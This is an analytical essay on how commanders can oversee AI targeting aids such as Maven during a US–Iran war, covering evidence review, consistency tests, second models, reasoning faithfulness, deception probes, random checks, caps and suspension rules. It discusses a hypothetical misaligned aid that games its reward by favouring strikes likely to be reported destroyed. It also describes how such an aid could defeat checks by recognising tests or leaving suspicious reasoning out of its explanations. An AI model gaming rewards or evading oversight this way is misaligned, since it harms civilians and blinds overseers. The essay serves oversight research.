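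A bipartisan bill would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the Minab database entry was itself a non-AI source. Unless the rule also requires a recent source, an officer could comply by looking up the same wrong entry.

Evidence review fails when reviewers have no time for it. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing the 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 333 hours, or 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A large armed force can staff that. But if reviewers work at the pace that Palantir's Sankar described for planning, about 14 seconds per strike, they can confirm little more than that a source exists. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people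 in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Review also fails when the aid chooses what the reviewer sees. Suppose an archive holds 20 pictures of a site, and a long truck that could be a launcher appears in four of them. If the aid attaches only those four, the reviewer sees a possible launcher in every picture. Reviewers should therefore pull pictures from the archive themselves, including the newest, an old one and a few at random.

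A reviewer can check every source correctly and still approve a misaligned aid. When the aid that favours trucks recommends one, the truck may really be a launcher, and every fact in the file may be right. The fault is that the aid ranked the truck above the tunnel entrance, so the reviewer also has to examine some of the options the aid ranked lower.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Reviewers with good evidence may still defer to the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most of the ten rounds, the cadet then received an opinion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.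 The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, which makes both groups look better than they were. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

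The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But this figure includes everyone who did not switch answers, apparently even people whose first answer was already right, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

The low rate for cadets is encouraging, but their task made it easier to judge the advice independently than targeting does. Cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against a picture guide. An analyst using Maven may see the software's label first and have nothing to check it against. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when an aid fails to raise an alarm, as reportedly happened at Minab.

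Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in training (4.6%). That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a misaligned aid with an excellent record of reported hits would get the same description. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving an aid may therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

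Simply teaching officers to distrust software would not solve this. The combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Asking the same question differently

In a consistency check, the overseer gives the aid the same case in different words or changes a fact that should not matter. Staff might reorder the options, rename the enemy unit, rotate the photograph or mention that the commander likes one of the targets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 research agenda, describes a similar experiment on language models, in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's assessment agreed with their view 80% of the time.

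An overseer can test the aid without knowing the right answer by checking whether its answer changes when it shouldn't. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a strict version of this test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one.

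A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is just as wrong, but its answers are consistent, so the check misses the error. In an example from the paper, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check exposes those six errors and misses the other four. In the paper's experiments, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the test set. It is least effective on models trained to be consistent.

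A misaligned aid passes for the same reason. Rewording the case does not change the chance that a strike on the truck will produce a "destroyed" report, so the aid puts the truck first every time.

Changing a fact that matters only to the suspected goal works better. Suppose the overseer tells the aid that soldiers will inspect the tunnel entrance after the strike, which raises the chance of a "destroyed" report there from 20% to 95%. The number of launches each strike would prevent stays the same.

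| | First choice without an inspection | First choice with an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Sound aid | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Mistaken aid, which thinks the tunnel is abandoned | Truck | Truck |
| Misaligned aid, which ranks by the chance of a "destroyed" report | Truck | Tunnel |

Only the misaligned aid changes its choice. For this test to work, the overseer has to guess correctly what the aid's misaligned goal is, and the aid has to take the inspection into account when it predicts the report. An aid that recognises the test could also defeat it by keeping its answer the same.

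### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of an aid's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, adding the second checker achieves nothing and the joint figure stays at 20%. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The last column applies the formula to the roughly 1,300 errors that the bad aid made in the invented version of the Iran campaign.

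| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Out of 1,300 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 52 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 156 |
| 1 | 20% | 260 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for two language models. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge claims as true or false and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. On three of the test sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair agreed on were false.

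Taking the second model from a different company may do little to avoid this. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer will learn more by testing a particular pair on planted cases than by checking whether the models come from different companies.

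*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A more accurate second model is usually still worth having, because it makes fewer errors overall.

Asking many models may reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions, often with high confidence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 52 models on 130 questions from the same benchmark and found no question that they all got wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, however, all the models failed the same 5.2%.

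But the overseer still has to know which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the majority vote often selected a shared mistake. Having a human check every question on which the models disagree would catch more errors, but with 15 models, at least one would differ so often that reviewers could end up checking almost everything.

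These measurements come from exam questions and short claims, not targeting. In targeting, the correlation could easily be higher, because two models that examine the same drone video can also both be misled by it. Analysts with a different sensor may do better. For example, a heat sensor could show that a wooden decoy launcher has no warm engine. But a second sensor does not guarantee an independent opinion, as pilots hunting Iraq's launchers found.

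A second model can share the first model's wrong goal as well as its errors. If developers trained both models on the same damage reports, both may rank targets higher when they are likely to look destroyed afterwards, and then they will agree about the truck.

### Reading the aid's explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This explanation is faithful if it represents what led to the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two ways an explanation can be unfaithful: it can state something that was not part of the model's reasoning, or it can leave out something that mattered.

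To test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers add a hint that points to one answer, find the cases where the hint changes what the model says, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. An overseer who planted 100 influential hints in targeting cases might find fewer than 20 mentioned in the explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier work in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but notes that an explanation can seem faithful and still omit key factors.

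The aid that favours trucks could write that the truck is in the open, that two sensors have confirmed it and that an aircraft is nearby. All of that may be true, but it leaves out the factor that decided the ranking, which was the chance of a "destroyed" report. Reviewers have good reason to stop if an explanation looks suspicious, but one that looks innocent is only weak evidence that the aid's goal is sound.

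Staff can also edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the ranking. They insert a false step, for example that the tunnel has collapsed, and let the model continue. If the ranking stays the same, the written reasoning probably did not determine it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this approach. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead follow the computation behind each written word through the model's layers and train a classifier to find where the explanation does not match it. The method worked on several datasets and kinds of model, but it has not yet been shown to work on anything like a targeting aid.

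Explanations may also become less informative. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model can learn to leave it out while behaving as before. Some parts of an aid, such as a vision model that labels trucks, write no reasoning.

### Looking for lies inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates, for example, whether the model believes what it is saying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false.

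They then tried the probes on AI agents secretly instructed to pursue a side task. After each step they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, supplied the answer "No" themselves, and read the activations. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7%.

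In another experiment, two models denied having a particular hidden goal. One of them did have it, but their denials were identical, so no reader could have recognised the lies. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is the strongest evidence so far that an overseer might detect a wrong goal without waiting for its effects.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when the overseer can tolerate few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 97.9% caught 56.8% of falsifications at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

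| False-alarm rate | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74 | 257 |
| 1% | 25 | 129 |

With either setting, most alarms would be false. The probe in *AgentDecept* was at a disadvantage because the researchers replayed text from Google's Gemini through a different model and read that model's activations. Reading the activations of the model that wrote the text might give better results, but the overseer would need the supplier's help or an open-weight model. Nemotron, which is on the Pentagon's list of replacements, would allow this, and Hollinsworth and colleagues included a version of it in their work.

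Probes for falsehood don't detect misleading truths, and a bare ranking contains few claims that could be false. The overseer should therefore ask the aid a direct question, such as whether striking the truck would prevent more launches than striking the tunnel. If the aid answers yes but internally represents the opposite, a probe could detect the lie. Other kinds of deception may need other probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 kinds of deception, and only eight ranked among the three best at detecting their own kind.

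Training can also stop an aid from lying without correcting its goal. The 2025 research agenda describes a hypothetical trading AI whose developers reward profit and punish insider trading only when they catch it. This AI might come to sincerely believe that its trades are legitimate. Similarly, an aid rewarded for "destroyed" reports could come to believe that trucks matter most, and a probe would correctly show that it was sincere.

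### Knowing what the aid knows

The overseer's task is hard largely because the aid has information the overseer lacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the remedy informed oversight. An overseer who knew everything the aid "knew" when it produced the advice, and judged the advice correctly in that light, could rule out misalignment. What the aid "knew" includes patterns it learned in training, even if it can't put them into words. For the aid that favours trucks, it includes the estimated chance of a "destroyed" report. An overseer who could see that this number determined the ranking would not need to wait for launch counts.

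Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that being cleverer than the aid is not enough to judge its advice. A general may understand the war far better than the software and still not have looked at the thousands of images behind one recommendation. *Informed oversight* notes that if the overseer is shown the aid's thought process, they must also understand how the aid's mind is built. Probes provide a little of that understanding, for a few narrow questions.

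*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows mathematically how harm can result when only the AI knows that an action is bad. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are harmful. Each harmful one causes a loss of ten units if nobody stops it. A check causes a loss of one unit and always stops the harm.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
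| Check nothing | 500 |
| Check everything | 1,000 |
| Check only the 50 that the aid knows are harmful | 50 |

Each check uses one unit and saves half a unit on average, so an officer who knows only the average will reasonably check nothing. The aid could identify the 50 bad cases, but the officer has no reason to believe its report. Tong's AI shares the person's goals and would benefit from being believed. A misaligned aid might have no reason to identify the 50 cases, so the overseer would have to get the information some other way.

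Informed oversight also does not cover harm that the aid did not foresee. If the reported causes of the Minab strike are right, an overseer who knew everything in Maven's data would have seen the same wrong entry. The 2025 agenda classes such cases as mistakes. It names military use as one of the two settings where mistakes could most plausibly do severe harm, because competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks.

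### Comparing the signals

The checks need different kinds of known answers before an overseer can tell how far to trust them.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Does it need ground truth to calibrate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence review | Old, missing or contradictory sources | A wrong goal behind correct facts | Yes, planted errors to measure how many reviewers find |
| Rewording the case | Unstable answers | Errors and wrong goals that stay the same | No |
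| Changing a fact tied to a suspected goal | That particular goal | Goals nobody suspected | No, if the fact clearly shouldn't change the ranking |
| Second opinion | Errors that only one checker makes | Errors and goals that both share | Yes, to measure how far their misses overlap |
| Written reasoning | Motives and errors that the aid writes down | Whatever it leaves out | No strike results, only planted hints |
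| Probes | Statements that the model represents as false | Sincere errors and misleading truths | No strike results, but examples of known lies |

These checks are not necessarily independent, so an aid can pass several of them because of one shared error. At Minab, the military database contained a false entry. A source review confined to that database, a second model reading it and a probe for lies would probably all have found nothing wrong, because each would have started from that entry. A reviewer who compared a recent photograph with an old one would have been much more likely to notice the school.

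## Limiting reliance while results are outstanding

An overseer with a clean source review and good test scores may still have no reliable results, and must decide how far to use the aid in the meantime. Commanders can use it for only some kinds of target, limit how many strikes they order before results arrive, and agree beforehand on what would make them stop. All of these measures require checked results, which are scarce because every check takes an inspector, an analyst or a satellite away from other work.

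### Spending a fixed number of checks

In an invented example, forces carry out 1,000 strikes on a decision aid's advice, reviewers flag 100 of them as doubtful, and the overseer can check only 100. Checking only the flagged strikes would leave the other 900 unchecked.

| | Flagged strikes | Other strikes | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Real errors | 30 | 45 | 75 |
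| Error rate | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |

Suppose a decision aid makes 75 errors in 1,000 strikes, and reviewers flag 100 of those strikes. Checking all the flagged strikes turns up 30 errors. An overseer who treats the flagged strikes as typical will put the aid's error rate at 30%, and one who assumes the other 900 were sound will put it at 3%. The real rate is 7.5%. Retraining the aid to avoid whatever reviewers flag can also improve its record without reducing its errors. It may still make 75 errors, but with only ten of them in flagged strikes.

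The remedy is to give every strike some chance of a check. Suppose the overseer draws 20 flagged strikes and 80 others by lot. On average, checkers will find six errors in the first group and four in the second. Each check in the first group represents five strikes, and each in the second represents 11.25, so the estimate is

6 × 5 + 4 × 11.25 = 75 errors

This estimate is lower than the raw error rate of 10% (ten errors in 100 checks), which is too high because the overseer checked a larger share of the flagged strikes. With so few checks, the estimate is rough, and the likely range is about 3% to 12%. The overseer should also check some strikes from each class of target, including underground sites.

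Checkers then have to examine the sites they drew, because the sample is no longer random if they swap a dangerous site for an easy one. Suppose they can reach only 60 of the 80 sites and find three errors there. The error rate among the 80 could be anywhere from 4% to 29%, depending on the 20 sites they couldn't reach, and they should report both figures.

Any checks left over should go where the expected loss from an error is greatest, which may not be where an error is most likely. Suppose a strike on an empty desert track has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste one bomb, which counts as one unit of loss. A strike on a building among homes has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but an error would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected losses are 0.3 and 2 units, so the check should go to the strike on the building, even though it looks sound. It has to be done before the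 strike to prevent an error. Random checks measure the error rate, so they can be done afterwards without delaying anyone.

### What to write down before the strike

A checker who reaches a site months later needs to know what the aid advised and why. For the truck beside the shed, the record might look like this.

| What staff record | Entry |
|---|---|
| The advice | Strike the truck first; the tunnel entrance is fourth on the list |
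| Its evidence | One drone video from 06:10, with no second sensor |
| Stated confidence | 85% that the truck is a launcher |
| What people changed | An officer moved the strike from noon to dusk |
| What would count as failure | The truck is not a launcher, the strike hurts someone in the shed, or a launcher fires from the area within 14 days |

Recording the aid's stated confidence lets staff test it later, because about 85% of the recommendations made with 85% confidence should prove right. Recording officers' changes separates the aid's performance from theirs. If officers correct a fifth of its advice and staff keep only the final orders, the aid's worst errors disappear from the record. Staff should also record the software version.

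Staff need to define failure before anyone sees the damage. Otherwise, someone looking at a wrecked crane can decide that the aim was to destroy a military vehicle and call the strike a success.

Even a full log of the evidence can mislead reviewers. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story about software of a kind that armed forces already use. The system logs each piece of evidence behind a man's risk score, but the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Anyone who later saw only the log and the confirmation might think the analyst had weighed everything. A better record would show which items the analyst opened and for how long.

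Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes two Senate bills that would make such records compulsory. Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. The paper criticises the bills for giving little guidance on what information an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision.

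### Capping the decisions that await results

A cap limits how many decisions commanders may base on the aid's advice before they have reliable results from earlier ones. The overseer can calculate the cap from the harm that commanders would accept if the aid turned out to be bad. Suppose commanders will tolerate 20 extra errors. With the error rates used earlier, 5% for an acceptable aid and 10% for a bad one, a bad aid would make an average of 20 extra errors in 400 decisions, so the cap would be 400.

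20 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 400 decisions

According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At that pace, forces would reach the cap in about 19 hours. If results took 30 days to arrive, the cap would allow an average of only 13 decisions a day.

Few commanders would accept that for a whole campaign, so a separate cap for each class of target is more realistic. The overseer might allow 400 outstanding decisions for vehicles in open country but only 20 for buildings among homes. Forces could still strike after reaching a cap, but staff would have to confirm each further target with evidence that did not come through the aid.

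The cap also needs a strict definition of a result. First damage reports arrive within minutes, so if they counted, the cap would hardly limit anything. Checkers will never visit all 400 sites, so a rule that required every check would block new batches indefinitely. A workable compromise is to pick 40 sites at random and let commanders start a new batch only when those 40 checks are back and the number of errors is acceptable.

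### Deciding in advance what will suspend the aid

Suppose the rule is to suspend the aid if the 40 checks show five or more errors. This table assumes that the checkers recognise every error.

| Aid's real error rate | Chance of suspension after one batch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 98% |

The rule quickly stops a very bad aid but usually misses a moderately bad one on the first batch, so the overseer still needs the larger test described earlier. It will also sometimes suspend an acceptable aid, with about a 39% chance of at least one suspension over ten batches. A suspension should therefore be a pause for investigation that commanders can tolerate, not a final verdict.

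Some findings are serious enough to justify limiting reliance on a system after one case. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. The idea resembles the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem. The Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. The Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record" in March, while the Minab investigation was still open, a step meant to secure the system's long-term funding.

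Such a rule would respond to the worst failures that people notice. It would do little about the misaligned aid that favors trucks over tunnels, because wasted strikes in open country may harm no civilians. To catch that aid, the overseer needs another trigger, such as the aid moving the tunnel to the top of its list when told that soldiers will inspect the site. Commanders should then suspend the aid for every class of target, since a wrong goal could affect all of them, whereas an outdated list affects only the targets on it.

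The cap should also fall if the results of the checks are not back by an agreed date. Otherwise, a commander could avoid ever suspending the aid by sending no inspectors.

These rules will fail if an armed force cannot work without the aid. If 20 people with Maven really do the work that once took 2,000, and the force keeps only those 20, suspending Maven removes most of its capacity to plan strikes. Its commanders will look for reasons to keep the aid running. A suspension rule is much more believable if the force keeps enough trained planners and regularly exercises them without the software.

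### A separate body with access to the ground

The people who apply these rules should not be judging their own success. In November 1944 the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up a large independent body of this kind, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, on President Roosevelt's instructions. Civilians held most of the influential positions, and the only prominent military officer was an adviser. As Allied armies advanced through Germany, the survey's teams examined bombed sites, read German records and questioned the officials who had run the war economy. They could not work in areas under Soviet control. The main report on Europe was ready by the end of September 1945, less than five months after Germany surrendered.

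The survey found that attacks on oil plants had badly hurt Germany, but found no evidence that raids on ball-bearing factories had measurably affected essential war production. The German air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the aircraft plants had come under attack. The survey could also assess the German power network, which the Allies had left alone because their planners judged it too resilient to bomb. The Germans knew it was vulnerable. Inspectors who visited only bombed sites would not have learned this, because of the selective labels problem.

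The survey was not fully independent. General Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, helped establish it and choose its chairman. Its verdict that air power was "decisive" suited his service, though it also reported expensive failures. Even with access to the ground, the survey concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the bombing from Germany's general collapse in 1945.

The Allies had this access because they had conquered Germany, and nobody has comparable access to Iran. But a government could copy other features of the survey, which began work before the war ended, had its own staff, and assessed what the bombing had achieved as well as what the bombs had hit.

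### American checking since 2025

The Pentagon's current programme for reducing civilian harm began in the first Trump administration, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of civilian casualties in the campaign against Islamic State. In March 2025, CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre for ethics and the rule of law, cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the programme and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that the administration could not close the Center of Excellence by itself because Congress had required it by law. According to Just Security, the policies were still in force on paper by July 2026, but their resources had "drastically diminished".

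The Pentagon has sped up its adoption of AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January strategy that requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. In May the department went from one authorised supplier of such models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluating the models. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability and control of AI one of its four priorities, but did not name an office to ensure them or direct any money to them.

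Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to adoption should have been removed, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. Late results make this worse. If a new model replaces the old one every two months and reliable results take three months, the overseer is always judging a model that forces no longer use. Decision records that include the software version would at least show which model the results apply to.

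### Satellite pictures that outsiders cannot get

Journalists and human rights groups use commercial satellite pictures to help check official claims. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video about new limits on access to these pictures. Planet Labs, a major supplier, told customers it was restricting access at the American government's request. Another supplier, Vantor, had already imposed similar restrictions and attributed them to its own policies. The limits cover wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed.

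Officials and members of Congress fear that Iran could use the pictures to find and attack American troops. The concern is serious because Iran has attacked American bases throughout the war. But pictures from the war's first days also showed American strikes on civilian sites and more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged.

An October analysis by the Associated Press, published by ABC News as *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), lists delays in releasing satellite images among the measures that impeded outside review. Reporters still combined images from several suppliers with interviews with four regional officials, and found that more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allies had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites through August. Their analysis covered damage to American bases and did not test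 American claims about strikes on Iran. However, Abdel-Ghani lists monitoring Iran's nuclear programme among the work that the restrictions put at risk.

Delaying satellite pictures does less harm than withholding them. A two-week delay adds two weeks to the wait for results, but it can protect troops who will have moved by then. If the sharp pictures are never released, outsiders may never establish what kind of building stood on a site or which weapon hit it. Military overseers would still see the damage through their own satellites, but they would lose a check independent of their own organisation.

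### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths. Six American soldiers died in an Iranian drone attack at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. If a check delays a strike on a loaded launcher by an hour, the next attack may come from it.

People also made terrible targeting errors before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, according to Just Security. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that AI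 can do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days.

The argument that checks take too long is strong for a launcher about to fire, but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. General Caine counted a little over 4,000 targets that emerged during the fighting, out of about 13,000. Staff may therefore have had time to check the others, almost 9,000, before the war began, when a few more days would have done little harm. The school in Minab, which had been in military records for years, was one of these.

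Cooper's assurance is about who decides, not how the decisions turn out. The errors at Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul show that there was room for an aid to improve on people, but not that Maven has done so. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unless armed forces assess what happened after they used AI, they can't tell whether it is helping, and they don't learn from their mistakes. This seems right, and speed is not a good reason to skip the assessment, because random checks after a strike don't slow it down. The conflict with speed comes from checks before a strike and from caps, which do slow commanders down.

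An armed force could test whether the aid helps by randomly assigning comparable areas to two planning teams, one with the aid and one without, and checking a random sample of each team's strikes. At the error rates used earlier, it would need to check about 340 results per team. The team without the aid would probably strike fewer targets, so the overseer would have to compare what the strikes achieved as well as how often they went wrong. Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. This kind of comparison would help commanders decide which features to ask for.

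### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 (2012, last updated in 2023), the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, focuses on how people supervise weapons that can select and attack targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants to extend the directive to software that supports planning, develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks. The directive would then cover aids such as Maven.

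The law of war applies whatever software a commander uses. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that it is not. These duties concern individual attacks, so a commander who learns that a target is a school must call off that strike but may keep using the aid that recommended it.

Congress was considering further rules in 2026 as part of its annual defence bill. According to Just Security, the Senate's version would require commanders to be able to supervise and stop AI used in targeting. It would also require realistic testing, train staff to question the software, and set up a repository of incidents. The House's version includes a similar reporting programme. Leaders from both chambers negotiate a joint text, which typically passes in December or January.

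Just Security also points out that the Senate proposals do not systematically require assessments of civilian harm specific to AI, and that they do not cover reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to harm or address the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. The repository would collect only the failures that somebody noticed, which is the same weakness as checking only flagged strikes. Nobody could calculate an error rate from it unless the law also required random checks.
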